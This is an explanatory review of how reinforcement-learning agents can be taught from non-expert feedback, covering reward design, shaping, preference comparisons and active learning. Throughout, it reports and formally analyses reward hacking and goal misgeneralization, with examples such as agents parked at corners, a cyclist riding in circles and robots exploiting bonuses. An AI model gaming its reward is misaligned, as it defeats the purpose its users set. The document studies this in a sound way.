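# Teaching agents complex behaviour when the teacher is not an expert: specifying the task and economising on feedback

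## The problem of teaching an agent what an untrained user wants

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Someone has to supply the rule for calculating the reward. Traditionally an engineer has done this, but most people who might want to teach an agent something could not write such a rule.

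Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, say that agents should learn complex behaviours specified by non-expert users, within a reasonable time and from the sparse feedback a person can give. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set similar requirements for tasks that come without a reward. A solution should work where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. It should also let non-experts teach, scale to large problems and use little user feedback. These demands are hard to meet together, because large problems take a great deal of practice and nobody can watch all of it.

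### Terms

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function that gives a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded stretch of behaviour, the sequence of states and actions. The return is the total reward over a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

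G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. The specification is whatever the user provides to express what they want, whether a reward function, a goal, repeated praise or an English sentence.

### What the user wants, what the user states, what the agent learns

What a user wants, what they state and what the agent learns to pursue can all differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls these the ideal objective, the design objective and the revealed objective, the last being the one shown by the agent's behaviour. When the design objective differs from the ideal objective, the result is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on the stated reward but fails to achieve its purpose. When the revealed objective differs from the design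 objective, the result is goal misgeneralization.

Goal misgeneralization is easy to overlook in training. In one task, Arumugam and colleagues taught agents to walk to a gold block that always stood in the centre of a room. Because walking to the block and walking to the centre required the same steps, an agent could learn either goal, and nobody would know which it had learned until someone moved the block.

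A non-expert here is a person without training in machine learning or programming. Such a person may know the task very well, though often in a form that is hard to write down. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user has only an implicit understanding of the objective.

Published work uses the term "non-expert" loosely. The non-experts in Christiano and colleagues' study were mostly contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm and who read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but an author gave the feedback for two of the simulated robots. The trainers in the 2019 study were two of its authors, who left studying untrained users to future work. It is therefore worth checking who tested a method that a paper describes as being for non-experts.

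Experts have this problem too. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) reports that reward design is still done mostly by experts, who commonly work by trial and error and still produce reward functions that agents exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, reports that most experienced developers now expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, and advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

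### A patrol that stands still

Arumugam and colleagues also set their agent a patrol task, in which it should walk clockwise round the edge of the room without stopping. They note that an agent given positive rewards at the corners and negative rewards for crossing the middle would only learn to stay at one corner.

In a room of 10 by 10 cells, 36 of them on the edge, an agent moves one cell or stays put at each step. It receives a reward of +1 for each step at a corner and −1 for crossing the middle. A lap of the edge takes 36 steps and passes four corners, so patrolling earns an average of 4/36, or about 0.11, per step, while standing at a corner earns 1. The penalty makes no difference because neither behaviour involves crossing the middle.

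A user who saw this would patch the rule, and the natural patches fare as follows.

| Rule | Patrolling, per step | Best alternative, per step |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step spent at a corner | 0.11 | 1 (standing at a corner) |
| +1 for each arrival at a corner | 0.11 | 0.5 (stepping out of a corner and back in) |
| +1 for each step spent on any edge cell | 1 | 1 (standing anywhere on the edge) |
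| +1 for each clockwise step along the edge | 1 | less than 1 (regular pauses or detours) |

Both corner rules are misspecified, meaning that the behaviour that scores best is not the one the user wants. The edge-cell rule is underspecified because patrolling clockwise, patrolling anticlockwise and standing still all satisfy it equally well, so which one the agent learns is a matter of luck. No rule that depends only on the agent's present cell can make patrolling score higher than standing still. A patroller's average reward is the average value of the 36 edge cells, and an agent standing on the most valuable of them always gets at least that much. Rewarding movement in a given direction breaks the tie. A night watchman knows how to patrol a building but has never had a reason to think about how a reward rule can go wrong in these ways.

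The corner rule also shows a common mistake. Passing through corners is a means of patrolling, but the rule rewards it as an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that people's reward functions often mix means and ends, and give a simple example where even a slight mixture leads to very poor performance as measured by the true reward.

### Why the right reward is slow and the fast one is often wrong

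The user could instead leave out the details and reward only success. For the walk to the gold block, Arumugam and colleagues kept a score that the agent never saw: +200 for arriving, −1 for each step, and a limit of 200 steps. This score specifies the task well, but an agent learning from it would get exactly −200 for every failed attempt, whether it had come within a step of the block or spun on the spot. Until it reached the block by chance, it could not tell from the score which attempts were better.

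Rewarding intermediate steps speeds up learning, but it can also introduce mistakes. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle with a row of positions between it and a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal, so a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The rider can now gain reward forever by moving back and forth. The same problem arose in a real experiment in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar pitfall, in which a football robot given a bonus for touching the ball "vibrates" against it and never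 tries to score.

Specification and efficiency are therefore one problem. A user who wants the agent to learn faster has to give it more information, and may get any of it wrong.

Some hints are safe, though. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can add a bonus of the following form to any reward function without changing which policies are best:

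F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is the action, s′ is the state it enters, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns each state a number, typically a guess at how promising it is. The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses that gain if it returns. In the bicycle example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so the two moves together lose 2, as they did without the hint.

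The general reason is that the bonuses cancel. Summed along a trajectory of T steps, with discounting, they come to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the last state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot change, so the bonuses don't favour any policy over another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length the guarantee fails unless every terminal state has zero potential. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best.

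The guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several standard algorithms, a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential as its first estimate of how good each state is. Practice can overwrite that estimate if it is wrong. A good estimate saves time, and in the 1999 paper potentials based on the distance to the goal cut learning time substantially.

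The result helps an untrained user less than one might hope. It protects the original reward from bad hints, but it also preserves any mistake in that reward, such as rewarding the agent for standing at a corner. It also requires advice as a number for every state, which is not how people tend to give it. Even engineers often do without the result. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee.

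### Ways of telling the agent

A reward function is only one channel among several. For the patrol and the gold block, the main ones would look like this:

- a goal, meaning a state to reach: "be at the gold block" (a patrol has no final state, so a goal of this kind cannot express it);
- reward numbers, such as +1 for each clockwise step along the edge;
- evaluative feedback: the user presses "good" as the agent rounds a corner and "bad" as it stops;
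- comparisons: the user watches two clips and picks the better patrol;
- demonstrations: the user steers the agent round a lap;
- corrections: the user nudges the agent back to the wall when it cuts across the room;
- language: "walk round the room clockwise and keep to the wall".

A demonstration requires a user who can do the task, and a correction requires one who can improve on what the agent just did. To compare two clips of the agent's behaviour, the user only needs to recognise good behaviour. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, though they name exceptions, such as questions with a yes-or-no answer.

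*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly all of these channels in the same way, as a choice from a set of options that gives evidence about the reward the user has in mind. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the user could have shown. When the user switches a robot off, the other option is to let it keep running.

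People choose imperfectly, so the inference needs a model of their errors. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, which for comparisons goes by the name Bradley–Terry. If trajectories A and B have returns R(A) and R(B) under the reward the user has in mind, then

P(user picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

where β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. Say A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. With β = 1 the user picks A about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. At β = 0 the answer is a coin toss. Only the difference between the returns matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Close calls therefore produce many wrong answers and obvious ones produce few.

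Christiano and colleagues thought the formula overestimated how reliably people answer in obvious cases, since a tired or distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button however large the difference. They therefore also assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and means that no answer is more than 95% certain. Neither version allows for a user with a consistent bias, such as preferring the patrol that looks brisk to the one that covers the area.

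### Two budgets

Teaching an agent takes both human input and practice. Human input is measured by the number of answers, button presses or demonstrations and the time they take, while practice is measured by the number of steps the agent takes in its environment. A method has high feedback efficiency if it needs few human inputs to reach a given level of performance, and high sample efficiency if it needs little practice. A method with one kind of efficiency does not necessarily have the other.

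How the amount of feedback relates to the amount of practice depends on whether the user must be present while the agent practises. If the agent learns directly from each "good" and "bad", it learns little when no one is watching, so training can last only as long as the user is willing to watch. Arumugam and colleagues trained agents this way on simple tasks, with fewer than a hundred signals over 10 to 15 minutes. The alternative is a reward model, a reward function that a program learns from the user's answers and then uses to score the agent in the user's absence. Using one, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, but Arumugam and colleagues point out that the method could still take millions of steps. These steps take computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot they take days and wear out parts, so human effort alone is a poor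 guide to whether a person could teach a real machine this way.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of what researchers know about these questions depends on who or what did the teaching. Proofs establish what a specification can express and how many answers suffice, for any user who meets their assumptions. Simulated users are programs that answer from a reward function the experimenter already has. They let experimenters count answers exactly and repeat a run many times, but their answers follow whatever error model the experimenter chose. Experiments with human trainers avoid this artificiality, but usually involve few trainers and small tasks. Controlled studies vary one thing at a time and can test whether praise, comparisons and written rewards mean what the algorithms assume. When a language model writes the reward from a user's description, it is unclear how much expert help went into the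 set-up. Studies with crowds, contests and physical robots involve harder tasks and messier conditions, which make it difficult to tell what caused a success. Language-model agents that act on everyday instructions come closest to how untrained people now use such systems, though their behaviour reflects earlier training as well as the instruction.

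## Theory: what a specification can express and what feedback can reveal

In the patrol task, no reward based only on the agent's current cell could make walking round the room better than standing still. The problem was the form of the specification, so choosing the reward values more carefully would not have helped. Proofs can show how general such problems are.

### Tasks that no reward can express

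Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask whether any reward function fits a given task. They consider three kinds of task. A user may name a set of acceptable policies, such as patrolling the room in either direction. A user may rank policies, putting patrolling above standing still and standing still above leaving the room. Or a user may rank trajectories of a fixed length, for example putting those that reach the goal safely in under thirty steps above those that reach only a subgoal in under twenty. The rankings can be partial, so the user needn't compare every pair.

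For each kind of task, they proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. A Markov reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It "expresses" a task if the returns it produces from the starting state match the task exactly. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor.

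Without memory, no reward can express the either-way patrol, a task in which the clockwise and anticlockwise patrols should tie for best, with everything else worse. Both patrols pass through every edge cell, so a step in either direction must be a best move at each one. But then an agent that shuttles forever between two neighbouring edge cells, stepping clockwise from one and anticlockwise from the other, also makes only best moves, so its return is as high as a patroller's. Abel and colleagues make the same argument with two states, two actions and a task that requires a different action in each state.

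Some of the counterexamples are harmless. In one, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other, but no user would see the difference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates this case from the one in which accepting two policies entails accepting others. To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem is therefore not limited to contrived cases, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about.

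### What the agent has to remember

Giving the agent memory removes this obstacle. Suppose the patrolling agent remembers the last corner it visited and earns +1 for arriving at the next corner clockwise. Neighbouring corners are nine steps apart, and if the agent can't move diagonally, the edge is the only shortest route between them. Patrolling then earns 1 every nine steps, while walking back and forth between two corners earns 1 every 18. Standing still earns nothing, and neither does stepping out of a corner and back in, the behaviour that exploited the earlier rule about arrivals. If the patrol can go in either direction, the agent must instead remember the last two corners it visited and earn +1 for reaching any other corner.

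A reward machine is a compact way to write such a rule. It consists of a few memory states and a list of events that move it between them, each with a reward. The clockwise patrol needs four memory states, one for each corner the agent could have visited last. If the last corner was the north-west one, arriving at the north-east corner gives a reward of 1 and changes the memory to "north-east". Arriving at the south-west corner gives no reward and changes the memory to "south-west". Other moves change nothing. The reward is Markov again once the state includes both the cell and the memory, so ordinary learning algorithms still work, but there are more states to learn about, up to 400 in a room of 100 cells.

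*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that no Markov reward can. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the stairs" or "eventually reach the door", can also do this, but it cannot express every ordering, including some that Markov rewards can. A reward can also score each step with several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind characterises the set, but it offers no accompanying algorithm.

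Expressing the task is therefore less of an obstacle than the impossibility theorem suggests, provided someone works out what the agent should remember. A night watchman could easily tell the agent to "go round the corners in order" without realising that it needs to remember which corner it visited last.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that either finds a Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists. It requires a complete description of the environment and, for the first kind of task, a list of acceptable policies, which an untrained user could hardly supply. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a reward that works in one environment may not work in another.

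### What feedback leaves open

Suppose a suitable reward function exists and the agent tries to infer it from feedback. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, even with unlimited data. The agent cannot distinguish between these functions, so the reward is only partially identifiable. This is often harmless. For example, potential-based bonuses leave the best policies unchanged, so the agent cannot infer from perfect demonstrations whether the user's reward includes them, but an agent that only needs a best policy does not need this information.

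Comparisons do well under this analysis. If users follow the noisy-rational model and compare every possible fragment of behaviour many times, their answers determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. Much of the information comes from the users' mistakes, since error-free answers would reveal only which option is better, not by how much. With β = 1, for example, a user picks an option worth 3 over one worth 2 about 73% of the time, and that rate reveals that the gap is 1.

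The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Three outcomes might be worth 10, 9 and 0 to one user, and 10, 1 and 0 to another. If both users compare the outcomes without error, they give the same answers. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average to each user, so the first should prefer the middle outcome and the second should prefer the coin toss. An agent that knows only the order of the outcomes can't tell which to choose.

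These results assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the algorithm assumes. They depend heavily on the last assumption. If a tired user's mistakes don't follow the assumed formula, an agent that infers the strength of preferences from error rates will misjudge that strength.

The ambiguity becomes more dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a step on a wet floor lands on the cell ahead half the time and in a puddle half the time. A reward of 2 for the cell ahead and 0 for the puddle averages 1 per step, as does the reverse, so demonstrations on the wet floor cannot distinguish the two. Once the floor is dry and every step lands on the cell ahead, the first reward gives 2 per step and the second gives 0.

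Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for rewards that can depend on the next state. If feedback reveals only what could be calculated from the expected return of each action, as demonstrations do, then the learned reward could have any average value for an action whose effects change in the new environment. Comparisons of short fragments avoid this problem because they can score each outcome of an action separately, but they still reveal nothing about steps that were impossible in training.

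### Aims and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how people turn aims into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Even an agent that can predict exactly what a person will do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function on that basis.

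A more ordinary case shows why this matters. A woman walks to work by a 12-minute route although an alley would take 5 minutes. Each minute counts as −1. She may know the alley is safe but dislike it, which counts as another −10. Or she may not mind the alley itself but wrongly believe she has a 10% chance of being robbed there, with a robbery counting as −100.

| Explanation | Detour, as she sees it | Alley, as she sees it | Alley, in fact |
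|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the alley | −12 | −15 | −15 |
| She falsely believes it is dangerous | −12 | −15 | −5 |

Each route has the same value to her under either explanation, so both explanations predict the same choices and, under the noisy-rational model, even the same rate of lapses. Yet an agent planning her route should keep to the detour in one case and take the alley in the other. Telling her that the alley is safe and seeing whether she changes her route can distinguish the two only if she believes what she hears and acts on it, which is another assumption about how she thinks.

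Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out even the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward together. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are that the person has no aims and just happens to act that way, and that their only aim is to do exactly what they do. The explanation that they want the opposite of what they seem to want, and plan perversely enough to fail at it, is about as simple as the sensible one. These results hold for any reasonable choice of programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, citing the variety and detail of human biases.

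The agent needs normative assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake, and it cannot get these from observation alone. The noisy-rational model is one such assumption. Researchers can test it most directly when they already know what people are trying to achieve, for instance because they assigned the goal.

### When a slightly wrong reward is safe to optimise

Feedback rarely determines the reward completely, so the agent usually works with a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the reward the user has in mind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the user values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable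 if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

The safe proxy becomes hackable as soon as the robot can clean a room on some days but not others. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the attic on nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

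The general theorem has the same logic. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each thing it does, weighted by how often it does it. If the agent can do slightly more of any one thing at the expense of another, and two rewards imply different trade-offs, some such change will raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. So in a finite environment with Markov rewards, and with random policies allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. However, if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

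Taken literally, the theorem implies that almost every reward ever used is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue a policy that solves climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes would never find. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. This fits how people choose rewards, by looking at familiar behaviour, but leaves open what happens once training moves the agent away from that behaviour.

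Designers commonly leave something they value out of a specification, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when further optimisation must then do harm. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the system optimises a proxy that includes only the first two, which it can measure. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, so anyone judging the proxy by these early results would trust it. After that the proxy keeps improving but the total falls, to about 14 when revenue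 and engagement reach 7.1 each and the others reach zero.

The loss stops there because, in this formula, pushing an attribute below zero frees no more resources. Their theorem describes when the loss need not stop. It assumes that the user always wants more of every attribute, that resources force trade-offs between attributes, and that the proxy omits at least one of them. If any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising the proxy eventually drives the user's utility below any given level. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the first condition holds, since each gain in revenue matters less than the last, while each further loss of well-being matters more.

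Two remedies work within the model. The agent can leave every omitted attribute as it was, which is hard if nobody has told it what those attributes are. Or the user can keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. Revising the proxy guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the user steps in. The user must also recognise which attributes matter most at each point, but doesn't have to list them all in advance. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

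### Low error, bad behaviour

A reward model can also have a low average error in testing and still be very wrong about a rare situation, since developers usually test it on examples like those in the training data. Suppose patrolling is worth 1 per step and standing in a doorway is worth 0, but the model scores the doorway at 10 and everything else correctly. If one test example in a thousand shows the agent standing in the doorway, the average error is only 0.01. An agent that optimises this model will stand in the doorway forever and earn no true reward.

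Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the return the agent loses by not following the best policy. They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still permit a bad policy. In the doorway example, an average error below 0.001 would rule out the mistake, because the doorway's own error would then be less than 1. If the doorway appeared only once in a million examples, the average error would have to be below one in a million. Showing the user what the agent does when it optimises the current model, and asking about that behaviour, helps to correct the error at the doorway, whereas adding more clips of good patrols does not.

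### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the stated reward will be wrong and ask what can be inferred from it about the reward the designer wanted. In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to encounter only dirt, grass and a target. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention. An agent that takes the reward literally treats lava as neutral and may walk straight across it.

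The method first needs a model of how designers choose rewards. It assumes that Alice is more likely to state a reward if an agent optimising it in her training environment would do well by her real aims. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If w is the set of weights she really wants, w̃ the set she states, and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that optimises w̃ in training, then

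P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior belief about the weights, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward that Alice could have stated. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of these rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample some of them or have the agent treat the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

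The training environment contains no lava, so every feature total for lava is zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula. Alice's statement therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs about that weight. Suppose the agent considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A path across one lava cell takes four steps, the way round takes six, and each step subtracts 1 from the score. The lava path scores −4 on average and the way round −6, so an agent that maximises the average still crosses, despite its uncertainty. The cautious agent instead compares the worst cases, −14 for crossing and −6 for going round, and goes round.

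The experiments used small grid maps and measured how often the agent touched lava, which made up about 5% of the test terrain. The cautious agent touched lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This was still true when the agent had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no label for lava, though both agents did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the three known types. The experimenters picked the stated rewards at random or fixed them in advance, with no human designer involved. The cautious agent would also have avoided the unfamiliar terrain if it had been something valuable, such as gold.

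In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that a user's stated reward comes from expectations about which states the agent will visit and how often, such as "reach the door" and "never enter the puddle", and not from one true reward. The user picks a reward that would produce this behaviour in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world breaks an expectation.

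Their argument against a single true reward uses two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. The user has them the wrong way round, so no reward can both look right to the user and lead the agent to the safe state. But in their model a reward attaches to an action in a state, and the agent cannot act in the final states, so the user can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever way the switches were wired. The example is therefore better evidence that users go wrong by rewarding means instead of ends than that no single reward could work.

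Their algorithm works backwards from the stated reward, assuming that the user's picture of the environment is known and that the user expects optimal behaviour. A state that no optimal policy visits in the environment the user pictures might be forbidden, and a state that every optimal policy visits there might be a goal. The algorithm then looks for a policy in the real environment that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If no such policy exists, it queries the user about the states that cause the conflict.

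On grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation alignment algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and none of its policies broke an expectation. A version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence that expectation alignment is the better method, because Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced the inference step in inverse reward design with a simpler rule, let only their own algorithm ask questions, and took the answers from the correct solution instead of a person.

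The two methods deal with different mistakes. Inverse reward design handles omissions by a designer who has considered how the reward works in a known training environment, which an untrained user may never have done. Expectation alignment handles false beliefs about the environment, and an untrained user could answer its questions, such as "do I need to avoid this place?" But it requires the user's beliefs as an input, and the walk to work example shows that the agent can't infer them from the user's behaviour alone.

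*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) avoids both requirements by asking the user for comparisons. The method trains an agent on the stated reward, then asks the user to choose between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which can be an older or simpler policy and need not be very good. From these choices it learns a correction to add to the stated reward. The correction is designed to leave the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the user, and elsewhere it tends to lower the score of the rejected behaviour instead of raising the score of the preferred one. For the patrol, a few comparisons between an agent parked at a corner and a clumsy patroller could be enough to remove the bonus for parking. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than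 learning a reward from scratch, but the choices came from a program that simulated users with the noisy-rational model.

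## Theory: how many answers and how much practice a behaviour needs

A few comparisons may be enough to remove one bad bonus. Learning a whole reward takes more, and information theory sets a lower bound on how many any method needs.

### The fewest answers that could suffice

Suppose the user's reward is a weighted sum of eight features the agent already knows, such as speed and distance from the wall, and the agent needs each weight to one part in a hundred. It must then pick one set of weights from 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, possibilities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the possibilities. Narrowing them to one therefore takes at least 8 log₂(100), or about 53, answers.

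Mistakes raise the figure. If the user picks the wrong option 20% of the time at random, then after each answer the agent can be only 80% sure which option is better. An answer with error rate p carries at most

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which for p = 0.2 is about 0.28. The minimum rises to about 191 answers. Under the noisy-rational model, the same user is a poorer source of information about close calls. The table takes β = 1 and supposes that every question has the same gap.

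| Gap between the options | User picks the better one | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| So large that the user never errs | 100% | 1 | 53 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 73 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.28 | 191 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 332 |

An agent that has to discover the features for itself, for instance from video, needs more answers than these figures indicate. The figures also leave out consistent bias, which does not average out, so extra answers only make the agent more confident in the wrong weights. They leave out ties too. A user who finds two clips equally good has to guess unless there is a third button for marking a tie.

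In another way, the calculation overestimates how many answers are needed, because the user wants good behaviour and may not need precise weights. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate patrols takes only about 10 bits. Zhou and Biyik's reward models, which were neural networks, learned from 60 simulated answers after a small warm-up set. Sixty bits are enough to specify only nine weights to one part in a hundred, yet agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. However, the agents learned from recordings, some of which already showed expert behaviour.

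### Questions worth asking

The answers to most questions provide far less than one bit of information, because the agent could have guessed them. For example, an agent learns almost nothing by asking whether the user prefers a patrol to a collision. To get near the minimum number of questions, the agent has to choose which ones to ask, which is called active learning.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did this for simulated driving with a method called volume removal. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and a comparison of two trajectories divides the space into weights that favour the first and weights that favour the second. An error-free answer would eliminate one side, so the best question cuts the remaining volume in half. Because real answers contain errors, the method makes the points on the losing side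 less likely instead of deleting them. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed, and in simulation their method learned faster than one that did not choose its questions.

*Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) also describes a small test of the method on people, with ten participants, five features and ten rounds of questions. Ten answers carry at most ten bits, or two per feature, which is enough to place each weight in one quarter of its range. The participants still saw an improvement.

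Volume removal can choose questions that people can't answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference. The paper also proves that showing the same clip twice gets the highest possible score, because the method favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for a question usually settled on a different one.

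Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain:

I = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and w is a set of weights that the agent still considers possible. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's weights, so it measures how hard the question is for the user. A question that shows the same clip twice scores 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible sets of weights would make the user pick A 95% of the time, and the other half would make them pick B 95% of the time, the question scores 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bit. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

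For the plate, asking the user to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at 5, and so does asking about 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose the user's ideal speed is 3 and each metre per second away from it lowers the score by one point. With β = 1, the user chooses correctly between 4.9 and 5.1 55% of the time, and between 2 and 8 98% of the time.

Planning a whole series of questions in advance is intractable, so both methods pick the best next question without looking further ahead. Each answer adds less information the more the agent already knows, so a series chosen this way gathers at least 90% of the information in the best possible series if it is about 2.3 times as long. The guarantee assumes a finite list of possible questions and exact calculation. Volume removal has a similar guarantee, but it concerns the volume removed, which a useless question can maximise. Because returns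 diminish, the agent should stop asking once the information from the best remaining question no longer justifies the user's time. Someone has to decide how many bits justify a minute of that time.

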